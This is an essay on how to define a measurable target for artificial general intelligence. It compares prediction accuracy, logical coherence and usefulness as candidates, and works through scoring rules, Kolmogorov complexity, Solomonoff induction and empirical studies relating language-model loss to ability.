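# How to Define a Target for Artificial General Intelligence

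## What is a target for artificial general intelligence, and why is it hard to name one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, a computer system that can solve many kinds of problems in many settings and learn to solve kinds its makers never planned for. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, gave that name to a field of research. They distinguished it from "narrow AI", programs for a single task such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. Anyone who wants to build AGI needs a way to tell whether they are making progress. A target is a stated criterion for judging which of two systems is closer to general intelligence.

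Chess has a target. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon explained that he picked the game for an early study of machine thinking partly because its moves and its goal, checkmate, are clearly defined. If two programs play a thousand games on the same hardware with the same clock, and one wins 600 and loses 200, we can say it is better without a theory of chess skill. Results can be circular (program A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A), but players handle this with tournaments and ratings.

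General intelligence has no agreed winning condition, as chess does. If one system proves theorems and another runs a warehouse, researchers have not agreed on any result that would rank the first above the second. They also disagree about whether AGI already exists. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition used to check the claim, only the one based on task performance supported it. One author did all the scoring, and it still needs an independent check. The broader point that the answer depends on the definition is fairly safe, though, because the families measure different things, and more evidence about the systems will not change that.

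### Definition, target, test and loss function

People often run four things together in this debate, and chess is a good place to pull them apart.

A definition specifies what a word covers, as in "Chess skill is the ability to win games of chess." A target ranks systems, which a definition doesn't have to do. Defining "tall" as "over six feet", for example, doesn't rank two people who are both under six feet. A test is a procedure that produces evidence about the ranking, such as the thousand-game match. A loss function is the number that a training procedure reduces as it adjusts a system.

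Shannon's program had no training and therefore no loss function, but its scoring formula served the same purpose. The formula was rough: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, half a point off for each badly placed pawn, and a tenth of a point for each available move. The program chose the move that led to the best score, assuming the opponent would reply as well as possible. This score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one wants. It is misleading in the middle of a queen exchange, when White has just captured and is nine points up but Black will recapture on the next move. Shannon saw this and restricted the formula to quiet positions.

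He also described a perfect formula, which would take only the values +1, 0 and −1 because every chess position is a forced win, a draw or a forced loss. Computing its value for the opening position by brute force, at one line of play per microsecond, would take more than $10^{90}$ years. So a target can be defined exactly even when no one can compute the best possible play.

Tests can also diverge from their targets. In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer imagined a company that cares about its workers' wellbeing and measures it by counting reported injuries. The easiest way to get a perfect score is to have nobody do any work.

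### How the field came to lack a target

The confusion is as old as the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its terms. He argued that if ordinary usage fixed their meaning, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator errs as often as before. Rohrer credits the test with giving a subculture of researchers a fixed target, but points out that it yields only a pass or a fail, which is of little help in comparing two systems that are both far from passing.

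Five years later, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) launched AI as a field. It started from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It listed seven aspects of the problem, including language, abstraction, self-improvement and the role of randomness in creative thought. In passing, it also defined a well-defined problem as one where a mechanical procedure can check whether a proposed answer is valid, but it offered no such check for intelligence itself.

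Most researchers then turned to narrower problems, where results were easier to check. When Goertzel and Pennachin tried to revive the original ambition, they conceded in their preface that general intelligence is "not a fully well-defined term". They still preferred it to "human-level intelligence", because human ability varies so much from task to task that it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine built differently. Rohrer, a member of the new community, said that it had not agreed on its goals, "leaving us without a clear target". A decade after Goertzel and Pennachin's book, Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, still found no clear mathematical description of properties such as creativity, flexibility and autonomy, which people routinely cite when describing AGI. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the present argument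 over whether AGI has arrived to people using different definitions without saying so.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang, a computer scientist who has worked on the question since the 1990s, separates a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets the objective of a research project. Wang accepts that the field can wait for a dictionary definition, since many sciences began without defining their subject. But anyone who claims to be doing AI already has a working definition, whether or not they have written it down, because it shows in what they choose to build and how they judge the result.

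Working definitions of AGI imply different goals. *Objective and Strategy*, notes for a university course on AGI, lists five: copy the structure of the brain, copy human behaviour, solve hard practical problems (as IBM's chess machine Deep Blue did), reproduce a collection of mental functions, or follow a general principle of rationality. The best way to achieve one of these is not the best way to achieve the others, so the target "build something intelligent" does not specify which of several quite different systems would satisfy it best.

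### What a good target should do

Wang borrows his four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced the same difficulty in 1950 with the concept of probability.

- Similarity: the new definition should stay close to the ordinary meaning. For intelligence, Wang takes this to mean that a normal human must count, that animals and machines must at least be able to count, and that a program for sorting lists should not.
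- Exactness: it should draw a sharp line, or at least fix a degree. Defining intelligence through "mind" or "understanding" only moves the vagueness elsewhere. Mathematics helps up to a point, since even a formal definition needs interpreting; the axioms of probability are exact, and people still argue about what a probability is.
- Fruitfulness: it should guide the work. A builder who has to choose between two designs should be able to get an answer out of it.
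- Simplicity: a simpler concept is easier to use.

A builder also needs to measure progress. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) require a definition of AGI to be assessable, meaning that it comes with a clear metric and suggests subgoals. They also require it to be feasible and internally consistent, where consistency means that a definition claiming generality must deliver it. They conclude that each of the well-known definitions fails at least one of these three requirements, and they propose a replacement.

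Their feasibility requirement seems too strong for a target. They reject definitions that demand strong performance on every computable task, because no system with finite resources could achieve it. That is a good objection to a goal that systems must reach, but a target only has to rank them. In chess, perfect play is out of reach, yet a match can still show which of two programs is better. Builders need a scale that gives measurably different scores to the systems they can actually make.

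The requirements also conflict. Making a definition simpler can mean dropping much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but keeping that meaning can leave the definition vague. Wang admits that the final choice is a weighted sum and that each researcher sets the weights subjectively. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about two machines and still choose different targets.

### Three candidates

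Three candidates come up often, and each can be defined mathematically. The first is accurate prediction, or how well a system's probabilities match what happens. The second is logical consistency, which means that the statements a system accepts do not contradict each other. The counterpart for degrees of belief is coherence, which means that they obey the laws of probability. For example, logically equivalent statements get equal probability. The third is usefulness, or how much a system's beliefs and computations help it reach a given set of goals.

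Suppose a building firm plans to pour concrete tomorrow and uses two programs to forecast the weather. Program A gives rain a probability of 0.7 and dry weather 0.4. Program B gives rain 0.3 and dry weather 0.7. The next day it rains.

A weather forecaster prefers A because it gave a much higher probability to what happened. One day proves little, so suppose the same pattern held over a whole season. A logician prefers B because exactly one of the two statements must be true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, and A's add up to 1.1. An engineer asks what each program would have led the firm to do. Suppose cancelling costs $1,000 and rain on fresh concrete costs $10,000. Cancelling then saves money on average whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. Both programs put the chance well above that, so the firm would cancel either way and the engineer would have no preference. If cancelling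 cost $5,000, the threshold would be 50%. Only A's forecast would then lead the firm to cancel and save the concrete, so the engineer would prefer A.

The three judges assess the same beliefs and reach three different verdicts, and the third verdict changes with the price of concrete. The word "intelligent" does not settle which judge to follow. Perhaps none of the three is right. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel called it presumptuous to assume that prediction and the pursuit of reward would characterize minds far beyond the human level.

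### Scoring a forecast

To compare forecasters one needs a penalty for being wrong. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability $p$ that a forecaster gave to an event and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of 80% rain:

- if it rains, $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$
- if it stays dry, $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. In base 2, which makes the unit a bit, the same forecast costs:

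- if it rains, $-\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$
- if it stays dry, $-\log_2 0.2 \approx 2.32$

Lower is better for both. Both are also proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest penalty on average by reporting its real probabilities. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is $q$ and reports $p$, the penalty it should expect is

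$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The report has no effect on the last term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$.

Some sensible-looking penalties, such as the plain gap $|p-o|$, lack this property. Someone who believes there is an 80% chance of rain and says so should expect a penalty of $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. If they claimed to be certain of rain, they would expect a penalty of only $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

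Proper scoring rules can still rank forecasters differently. Suppose it rains five days running. One forecaster gives rain a 100% chance on four of the days and 0.1% on the fifth, while another says 50% every day. The first has the lower, and so better, total Brier score (1.00 against 1.25), but the second has the lower total log loss (5 bits against almost 10). This is because log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, while the Brier penalty for one event never exceeds 1. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would do best on average under either rule, so the choice of rule matters only among imperfect forecasters. Every system anyone can build is imperfect, so "predict accurately" does not fully rank systems until someone also picks the rule.

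### Universal computers and Kolmogorov complexity

Some of the best-known mathematical proposals about general intelligence require a measure of simplicity. Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction, gives more weight to shorter programs that fit the data. The Legg-Hutter measure adds up an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

The measure starts from a universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other: feed it a description of another machine and an input, and it produces the output that the other machine would have produced. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop is one. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$, written as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes a chosen universal computer $U$ print $x$ and stop:

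$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since "print 0 a million times" is a short program. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

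The choice of computer affects how complex an object counts as being, but only by a bounded amount. A universal computer $U$ can run programs written for another, $V$, if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates between them. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, then $K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c$ for every $x$. This constant matters little when $x is very long and complex, but it can dominate when $x$ is short. An engineer can even make a particular string count as simple by designing a universal computer that prints it in response to a single bit.

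There is also no general way to calculate $K_U$. Suppose a program could calculate it for any string. Then a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program might be a few thousand bits long, but it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on the string's complexity, but no procedure can confirm in every case that no shorter program exists. Shannon's perfect chess formula would produce an answer after $10^{90}$ years, whereas no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity even with unlimited time.

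## Can accurate prediction be the target?

Much of what people call intelligence depends on predicting what will happen next. A driver brakes because she expects the car ahead to stop, and a doctor prescribes the drug he expects to work. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) argues that good actions need good decisions, decisions need predictions, and predictions need models learned from past observations. Some tasks that don't look like forecasting also involve prediction, such as answering a written question, which means predicting the text of a correct reply.

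Prediction is a serious candidate for a target because it also has a mathematical ideal that provably works on a very wide range of data.

### Solomonoff induction

Most people expect the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 to continue with 9. Legg (2008) points out in *Machine Super Intelligence* that the formula $2n-1+(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)$ also fits these four numbers but gives 33 next. Most people would still choose 9, because "the odd numbers" is a simpler explanation. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for simplicity into an exact rule.

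Write the data as a string of bits, and feed coin flips into a universal computer as its program. The chance that the output begins with the string $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, ignoring copies that differ only in unused bits at the end. Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves the chance that coin flips produce a given program, so shorter programs count for more. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$, where $x1$ means $x$ followed by a 1.

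The full sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to see how it works.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 bits | 8/64 | 010101…, alternating forever |
| G | 5 bits | 2/64 | 010111…, then only 1s |
| H | 6 bits | 1/64 | 011011…, repeating 011 |

After the bits 01, all three programs still fit. F and G print 0 next and H prints 1, so the probability of 0 is $(8+2)/(8+2+1)\approx 0.91$. If the next bit is 0, H drops out. F and G both print 1 next, but after 0101, F prints 0 and G prints 1, so the probability of 0 is $8/10$. If the next bit is 1 instead, F drops out after this single mistake, even though it is the shortest program and started with the most weight, and from then on the predictor follows G with certainty.

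If G really was the source, the predictor's total log loss is about $0.14+2.32=2.46$ bits, which is less than G's length of 5 bits. That is no accident. Any program $p$ that prints the data contributes its own term to the sum, so $M(x)\ge 2^{-\ell(p)}$, and therefore

$$-\log_2 M(x)\le \ell(p).$$

The total log loss over the string is at most the left-hand side, so it never exceeds the length of the shortest program that prints the string, no matter how long the string is.

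Sources with real randomness need a different statement, because nobody can predict a fair coin. Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, gives the bound he proved for them. Let $\mu$ be the true probabilities, $K(\mu)$ the length of the shortest program that computes them, and $x_{<t}$ the bits before step $t$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\;\le\;\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)\approx 0.35\,K(\mu),$$

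where $\mathbb{E}_\mu$ is the average over the data the source might produce. Each squared gap is the extra Brier penalty that the predictor should expect compared with a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If a 1,000-bit program describes the source, these extra penalties add up to at most about 347 over an infinite future. The predictor can therefore expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more on fewer than 35,000 occasions, and nobody has to tell it beforehand what kind of source it faces.

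### Prediction as compression

Arithmetic coding uses a predictor to compress data into a file whose length is about the predictor's total log loss in bits. Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance every day, and the weather is rain, rain, dry. The method starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It keeps the lower 80% for the first rainy day, the lower 80% of what remains for the second, and the top 20% of that for the dry day. The final interval has width $0.8\times0.8\times0.2=0.128$. Writing down a number inside it takes $-\log_2 0.128\approx 2.97$ bits, which is the forecaster's total log loss, plus at most two bits for rounding. Anyone with a copy of the forecaster can repeat the cuts and recover the weather from the number.

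Conversely, a compressor that shortens a string to $L$ bits has in effect assigned it a probability of about $2^{-L}$, so better prediction and better compression are equivalent.

Marcus Hutter turned this into a contest, usually called the Hutter Prize. Solomonoff describes it as a competition to find the best compressor for $10^8$ bytes of Wikipedia. Any such contest has to count the length of the decompression program too, or an entrant could store the whole text inside it. The total is then an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, and each new record tightens the bound. This is a good way to rank systems because anyone can check the result, and a single number always gives a consistent order, whereas in chess A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

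Solomonoff argued that better compression brings a machine closer to general intelligence because it speeds up search. Suppose a machine solves problems by trying out candidate programs, the most probable first. The time it needs is roughly the time for one trial divided by the probability it gave to the right candidate. If the machine compresses past solutions to half their length, the probability it gives to a similar solution rises to its square root. A probability of one in a million becomes one in a thousand, and the search runs about a thousand times faster. This is a good argument for predicting *solutions* well, but it is less clear that it applies to predicting Wikipedia.

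### Two gaps in the ideal

No program can compute $M$, just as none can compute Kolmogorov complexity, and better engineering can't change this. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, the bit to which the predictor assigns a lower probability. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor's probability is off by at least 0.5 at every step, so its total squared error grows without limit.

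Solomonoff was not worried by this, and for the purpose of defining a target he was right. We can rank two predictors by running both on the same data and comparing their total log losses. This doesn't require the ideal predictor, just as ranking two chess players doesn't require knowing perfect play.

The choice of universal computer causes more trouble. The interpreter's length $c$ limits how much both complexity and predictions can differ between two computers. By the invariance theorem applied to prediction, $M_U(x)\ge 2^{-c}M_V(x)$, so a predictor built on $U$ loses at most $c$ bits more in total than one built on $V$. On short data, a difference within this limit can reverse a prediction. Suppose a second computer has a 2-bit program for G's output and needs 6 bits for F's. After 0101, Solomonoff's formula now gives 0 a probability of $1/17$, whereas it gave $4/5$ with the first computer.

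Solomonoff saw this freedom as an advantage because it lets a designer build in existing knowledge, much as evolution equips an infant to expect air and language. But people often judge intelligence by how much someone works out from a few examples, and the theory gives no neutral answer when examples are so few.

Goertzel doubts that the ideal of accurate prediction fits very advanced minds. In his 2012 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he accepts that smarter people tend to be better at prediction. But he suggests that a mind far beyond ours might not experience time as linear, and that predicting the future might then matter little to it. He also quotes Matt Mahoney's comment that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, though their intelligence doesn't seem to have much to do with prediction.

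A defender would reply that Solomonoff's formula doesn't require the bits to arrive in chronological order. The string could encode a photograph with its right half covered. A timeless mind that inferred what it hadn't seen from what it had seen would still be predicting in this sense. There is also a proof that sufficiently general agents must have predictive models. Mahoney's examples are harder to answer, since it isn't obvious what evolution would be predicting. But builders don't have to rank evolution, and Goertzel himself says that nobody needs to settle these questions to build human-level AGI.

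### Good scores without the rule

A score on observed data can't measure predictions about things nobody observes. After 0101, a predictor that relies on F and one that relies on G have identical scores, because both programs print exactly those bits. If the record stops there, no scoring rule can distinguish them. Real records have many such gaps. When the building firm cancels because of the forecast, nobody finds out what the rain would have done to the concrete. A system could be wrong about every such question without lowering its score. Legg notes a related limit, which is that Solomonoff induction is passive, because its predictions don't affect what happens next.

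Even inside the record, a predictor can do well without finding the rule that produced the data. *Where is AI Headed?*, a blog post by Abram Demski (2013), gives the example of PAQ, then the leading program on a large text-compression benchmark. The benchmark text is in XML, a format that nests labelled sections inside one another. Every opening tag needs a matching closing tag, and the last tag opened must be the first closed. To follow this rule to any depth, a program has to keep track of which tags are still open. PAQ has no way to do this, and estimates the next bit from the bits just before it, using huge tables of what followed similar stretches. Demski explains that it does acceptably well because XML documents rarely nest very deeply.

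Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten tag names. A table needs 1,000 entries to cover every combination of three open tags, and ten billion to cover every combination of ten. The rule "close the last tag you opened" handles both. If one closing tag in 10,000 lies too deep for the table, the program has to guess among the ten names. Each guess adds about 3.3 bits to the prediction loss, or about 0.0003 bits when averaged over all closing tags. The missing rule therefore barely affects the score, even though the program could not reliably close the tags in a document with twenty levels. Demski wanted AI that could represent such rules, but he admitted that the trend was against this. Simple methods can learn the common cases one by one if they have enough data, though they often need exponentially more.

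### Orbits without gravity

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also worked for problems that Kepler's geometry didn't cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network trained only to predict would also get from predicting orbits to the laws that explain them.

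They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote the planets' positions as sequences totalling 20 billion tokens (the units that a language model reads). They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. The network had 109 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Its predictions on solar systems it hadn't seen had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the planet's last position.

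The researchers then tested what the network had learned by training copies of it on new tasks. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how a system evolves. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, briefly trained a separate copy of the network on each, and checked how each copy extended the pattern to new cases. If the network represented situations by these quantities, its copies should give similar answers when the quantities are similar. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

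The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of gravity directly, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions implied. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

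Networks trained on records of the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. They chose legal moves at least 99% of the time. But when the researchers trained some of them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces wrong while still allowing exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks had learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict moves. What they learned still helped on a new task, saying which colour had more pieces. A transformer first trained to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for one that started from scratch.

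The orbit result is limited evidence against prediction as a target. The simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and nothing in the training data required Newton's law of gravitation. A defender of prediction can fairly say that data on moons, tides and falling apples would have favoured that law, because a program with one short law and many facts is shorter than one with a separate trick for each kind of motion. The researchers also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025, whose training text does include physics, and mostly got poor force predictions. But they used only five solar systems and didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces.

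Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) made the difficulty clearer in a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*. They traced part of the failure to how the original study divided coordinates into 7,000 bins, whose order the network had to learn. They gave their own networks continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from compounding, and varied how many past positions a network could see. When a network saw 100 past positions, they could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it saw only the last two, they could read the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

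The networks that used more past points predicted better, because a curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise. So a builder who ranked these networks by accuracy would choose a Keplerian network over a Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues speculate, plausibly, that the Newtonian network would do better in situations unlike its training data.

### Does lower loss mean more ability?

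Developers of language models have a practical interest in this question because they want a model that can perform tasks, but they first train it to predict text. They track what is usually called "the loss", the model's average log loss on text held back from training.

A model's prediction loss is closely related to its performance on tasks. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved models and found that those trained on the same text to the same loss performed very similarly on test questions, even when their internal designs differed considerably. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching limited data, all fell on one curve relating loss to task results. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026),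 all seven models trained with altered copies of the text beat the ordinary model's average accuracy of 41.0%. The one with the lowest loss had the second-highest average, 42.9%. With models this small (150 million parameters), however, individual tests were too noisy to rank the methods finely.

Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly shows that models which predict one kind of text well also tend to predict another well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task performance by the loss on the correct answer, and the *Bridging* study did the same for its hardest tasks, such as maths problems, because small models hardly ever solve them. But the *Bridging* study's curve also held for plain accuracy on easier tasks, so the relation isn't just a result of measuring performance by loss.

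*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found a less consistent pattern. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, and performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, performance jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. How models rank can also depend on which text is used to measure loss, which the target "predict accurately" doesn't specify. On one question-answering task, models trained on one web collection looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

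Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) accept both findings in *Small-Scale Experiments*. The findings are compatible because models with equal loss could have equal ability even if ability fell as loss fell. Using loss as a target requires the stronger claim that a model with lower loss is more able.

That claim fails in some cases. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows a model with 160 million parameters through training. Its loss fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Over the same period, its accuracy at choosing between two names to complete a sentence dropped below chance and then recovered. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that larger models of chemical data reliably had lower loss, but in some settings the loss did not predict their performance on downstream tasks.

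If the target is general intelligence, the most awkward result is that a better predictor can learn less from further training. *LLMs on the Line* tested models without further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) added a second stage of training on reasoning tasks. Lower loss usually went with better results there too. But in one group, three versions of a billion-parameter model differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training. Their losses were 2.609, 2.621 and 2.706, and the two with the *higher* losses did noticeably better after the second stage, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have meant discarding the two better learners. These models are small by current standards, and the effect may not carry over to large ones.

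## Can logical consistency be the target?

A prediction score can only reward guesses that somebody later checks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described this problem in Arbital's *Learning and logic*. Suppose we want a machine-learning system to work out the mass of the Higgs boson, and we don't know the mass ourselves. The training procedure has nothing to compare the answer with, so we can't score the system on whether it got the mass right.

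Christiano suggested studying the problem in logic, where we can state a goal exactly even if we can't check whether a system has reached it. For example, a program $f$ might be short to write but take a billion years to run. Given an input $x$, we want a $y$ for which $f(x,y)=1$. One workaround is to train the system on programs quick enough for us to run, and hope that its skill carries over to $f$. Christiano was sceptical because nobody could tell whether it had. Another workaround is to train the system on experts' best guesses about the hard cases, but that produces a system that predicts what experts guess.

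Logical consistency looks like the missing standard because we can check it without knowing the answers. If a system gives a 90% chance that a program will print 0 and a 90% chance that it will print 1 instead, we can tell without running the program that at least one probability is too high.

### Why probabilities should be coherent

The standard for probabilities is coherence. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note by Hahn from a 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides coherence into three conditions. In these conditions, $P(\varphi)$ is the probability of a statement $\varphi$, $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not".

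- A trivially true statement has probability 1.
- $P(\varphi)=P(\varphi\wedge\psi)+P(\varphi\wedge\neg\psi)$ for any two statements $\varphi$ and $\psi$.
- Logically equivalent statements have equal probability.

Other familiar rules follow. If $\varphi$ is trivially true, the middle condition becomes $P(\psi)+P(\neg\psi)=1$. If $\varphi$ implies $\psi$, $\psi$ must be at least as probable as $\varphi$.

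The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. In the earlier example, weather program A gave rain a probability of 0.7 and dry weather 0.4, while B gave them 0.3 and 0.7. We can treat each probability as the price at which a program will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. A bookie can then sell A a rain ticket for 70 cents and a dry ticket for 40 cents. Exactly one ticket pays out, so A spends $1.10 to get $1 back, whatever the weather. Such a set of bets is called a "Dutch book". B's prices add up to $1, so the bookie can't do this to B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) recounts how Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this argument to support the laws of probability. There is a similar argument about preferences.

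We can also argue this without involving money, by comparing A's total Brier penalty before and after lowering both probabilities by 0.05 so that they add up to 1.

| Forecast (rain, dry) | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.70, 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.850 |
| A, adjusted: 0.65, 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |
| B: 0.30, 0.70 | 0.980 | 0.180 |

The adjusted forecast beats A in both kinds of weather. This illustrates a general theorem: for any incoherent set of forecasts about finitely many statements, some coherent set has a lower total Brier penalty in every possible case.

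The reason is geometric. A set of forecasts can be treated as a point in space, with one axis for each statement. Each possible case is also a point, with a 1 for every true statement and a 0 for every false one. In the weather example, the cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the cases, which here form the straight line between those two points. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the case that happens. If a forecast lies off the line, moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends, which lowers the penalty in either case. With more statements, the line becomes a solid shape with flat sides, but the same argument holds.

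The theorem guarantees only that *some* coherent forecast beats A, not that all do. B was perfectly coherent, yet its penalty on the day it rained was almost four times A's. Removing A's incoherence would have reduced its penalty by 0.005, whereas knowing more about the weather could have reduced it by up to 0.25.

### Which cases are possible?

The betting argument and the accuracy theorem both start from a list of possible cases. Listing the cases is easy for rain, but in mathematics, working out which cases are possible can require solving the whole problem.

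Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. A program that has not computed it might sensibly give each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, for a Brier penalty of $0.9^2+9\times0.1^2=0.90$. This forecast is coherent if all ten digits count as possible. But the definition of π allows only one, so the only fully coherent forecast gives the right digit a probability of 1 and every other digit 0. The theorem is still correct, but the better forecast it guarantees in this case is the answer itself.

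The laws of probability directly impose the same unreasonable requirement. If the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as $1+1=2$ does, so anyone certain of the axioms must be equally certain of both. The betting argument has this flaw too, because a bookie who has computed the digit can make a sure profit from a program that hasn't. To be safe from every such bookie, a program would have to know every logical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

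Hahn's version of coherence is more realistic. It applies to a mathematician with a finite memory, who keeps only a set $S$ of statements in mind. Two statements must get equal probability only if they can be proved equivalent using statements in $S$ alone. The mathematician can therefore be certain of the axioms but unsure of a consequence whose proof needs statements outside $S$.

A finite system could meet this standard, but the standard depends on $S$. A system that considers only "it will rain" and "it will not rain" is coherent as long as it gives them probabilities that add up to 1, while a system that considers a million connected statements has far more ways to be inconsistent. Counting violations would therefore favour systems that consider fewer statements.

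### The counterexample that never turns up

Suppose we had unlimited computing power and could check for every contradiction. Consistency would still leave a great deal open.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as in $8=3+5$ and $10=5+5$. Suppose the conjecture is true but the usual axioms of arithmetic don't prove it. A system could then accept those axioms, every example it ever checks, and the false statement "some even number is a counterexample". It would never run into a contradiction, because a proof that these statements conflict would also prove the conjecture from the axioms. A second system that accepts the conjecture would be just as consistent. Similarly, there are several conflicting theories about which terms of the lambda calculus are equal, and each is consistent.

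Perhaps probabilities can help, by making the conjecture more and more likely as examples pile up. Abram Demski tried something like this in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). He defined a probability distribution over theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". Like Solomonoff induction, it favours simplicity, but it builds theories out of logical statements instead of running programs. As Hahn describes it, the procedure has two steps:

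1. Draw a statement at random, giving a statement of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-\ell}$.
2. Keep drawing, but never choose a statement that contradicts the earlier ones or already follows from them.

The probability of a statement is the chance that this process makes it true. Each run builds a single consistent theory, so the probabilities are coherent.

In the 2013 blog post *Progress in Logical Priors*, Demski explained why this distribution never becomes certain of Goldbach's conjecture, no matter how many confirming examples it is given. The statement "there is a counterexample" is fairly short, so the process has some fixed chance of drawing it early. If the statement is 20 bits long, that chance is about one in a million. No list of examples contradicts the statement, so even a trillion successful checks cannot reduce its probability to zero.

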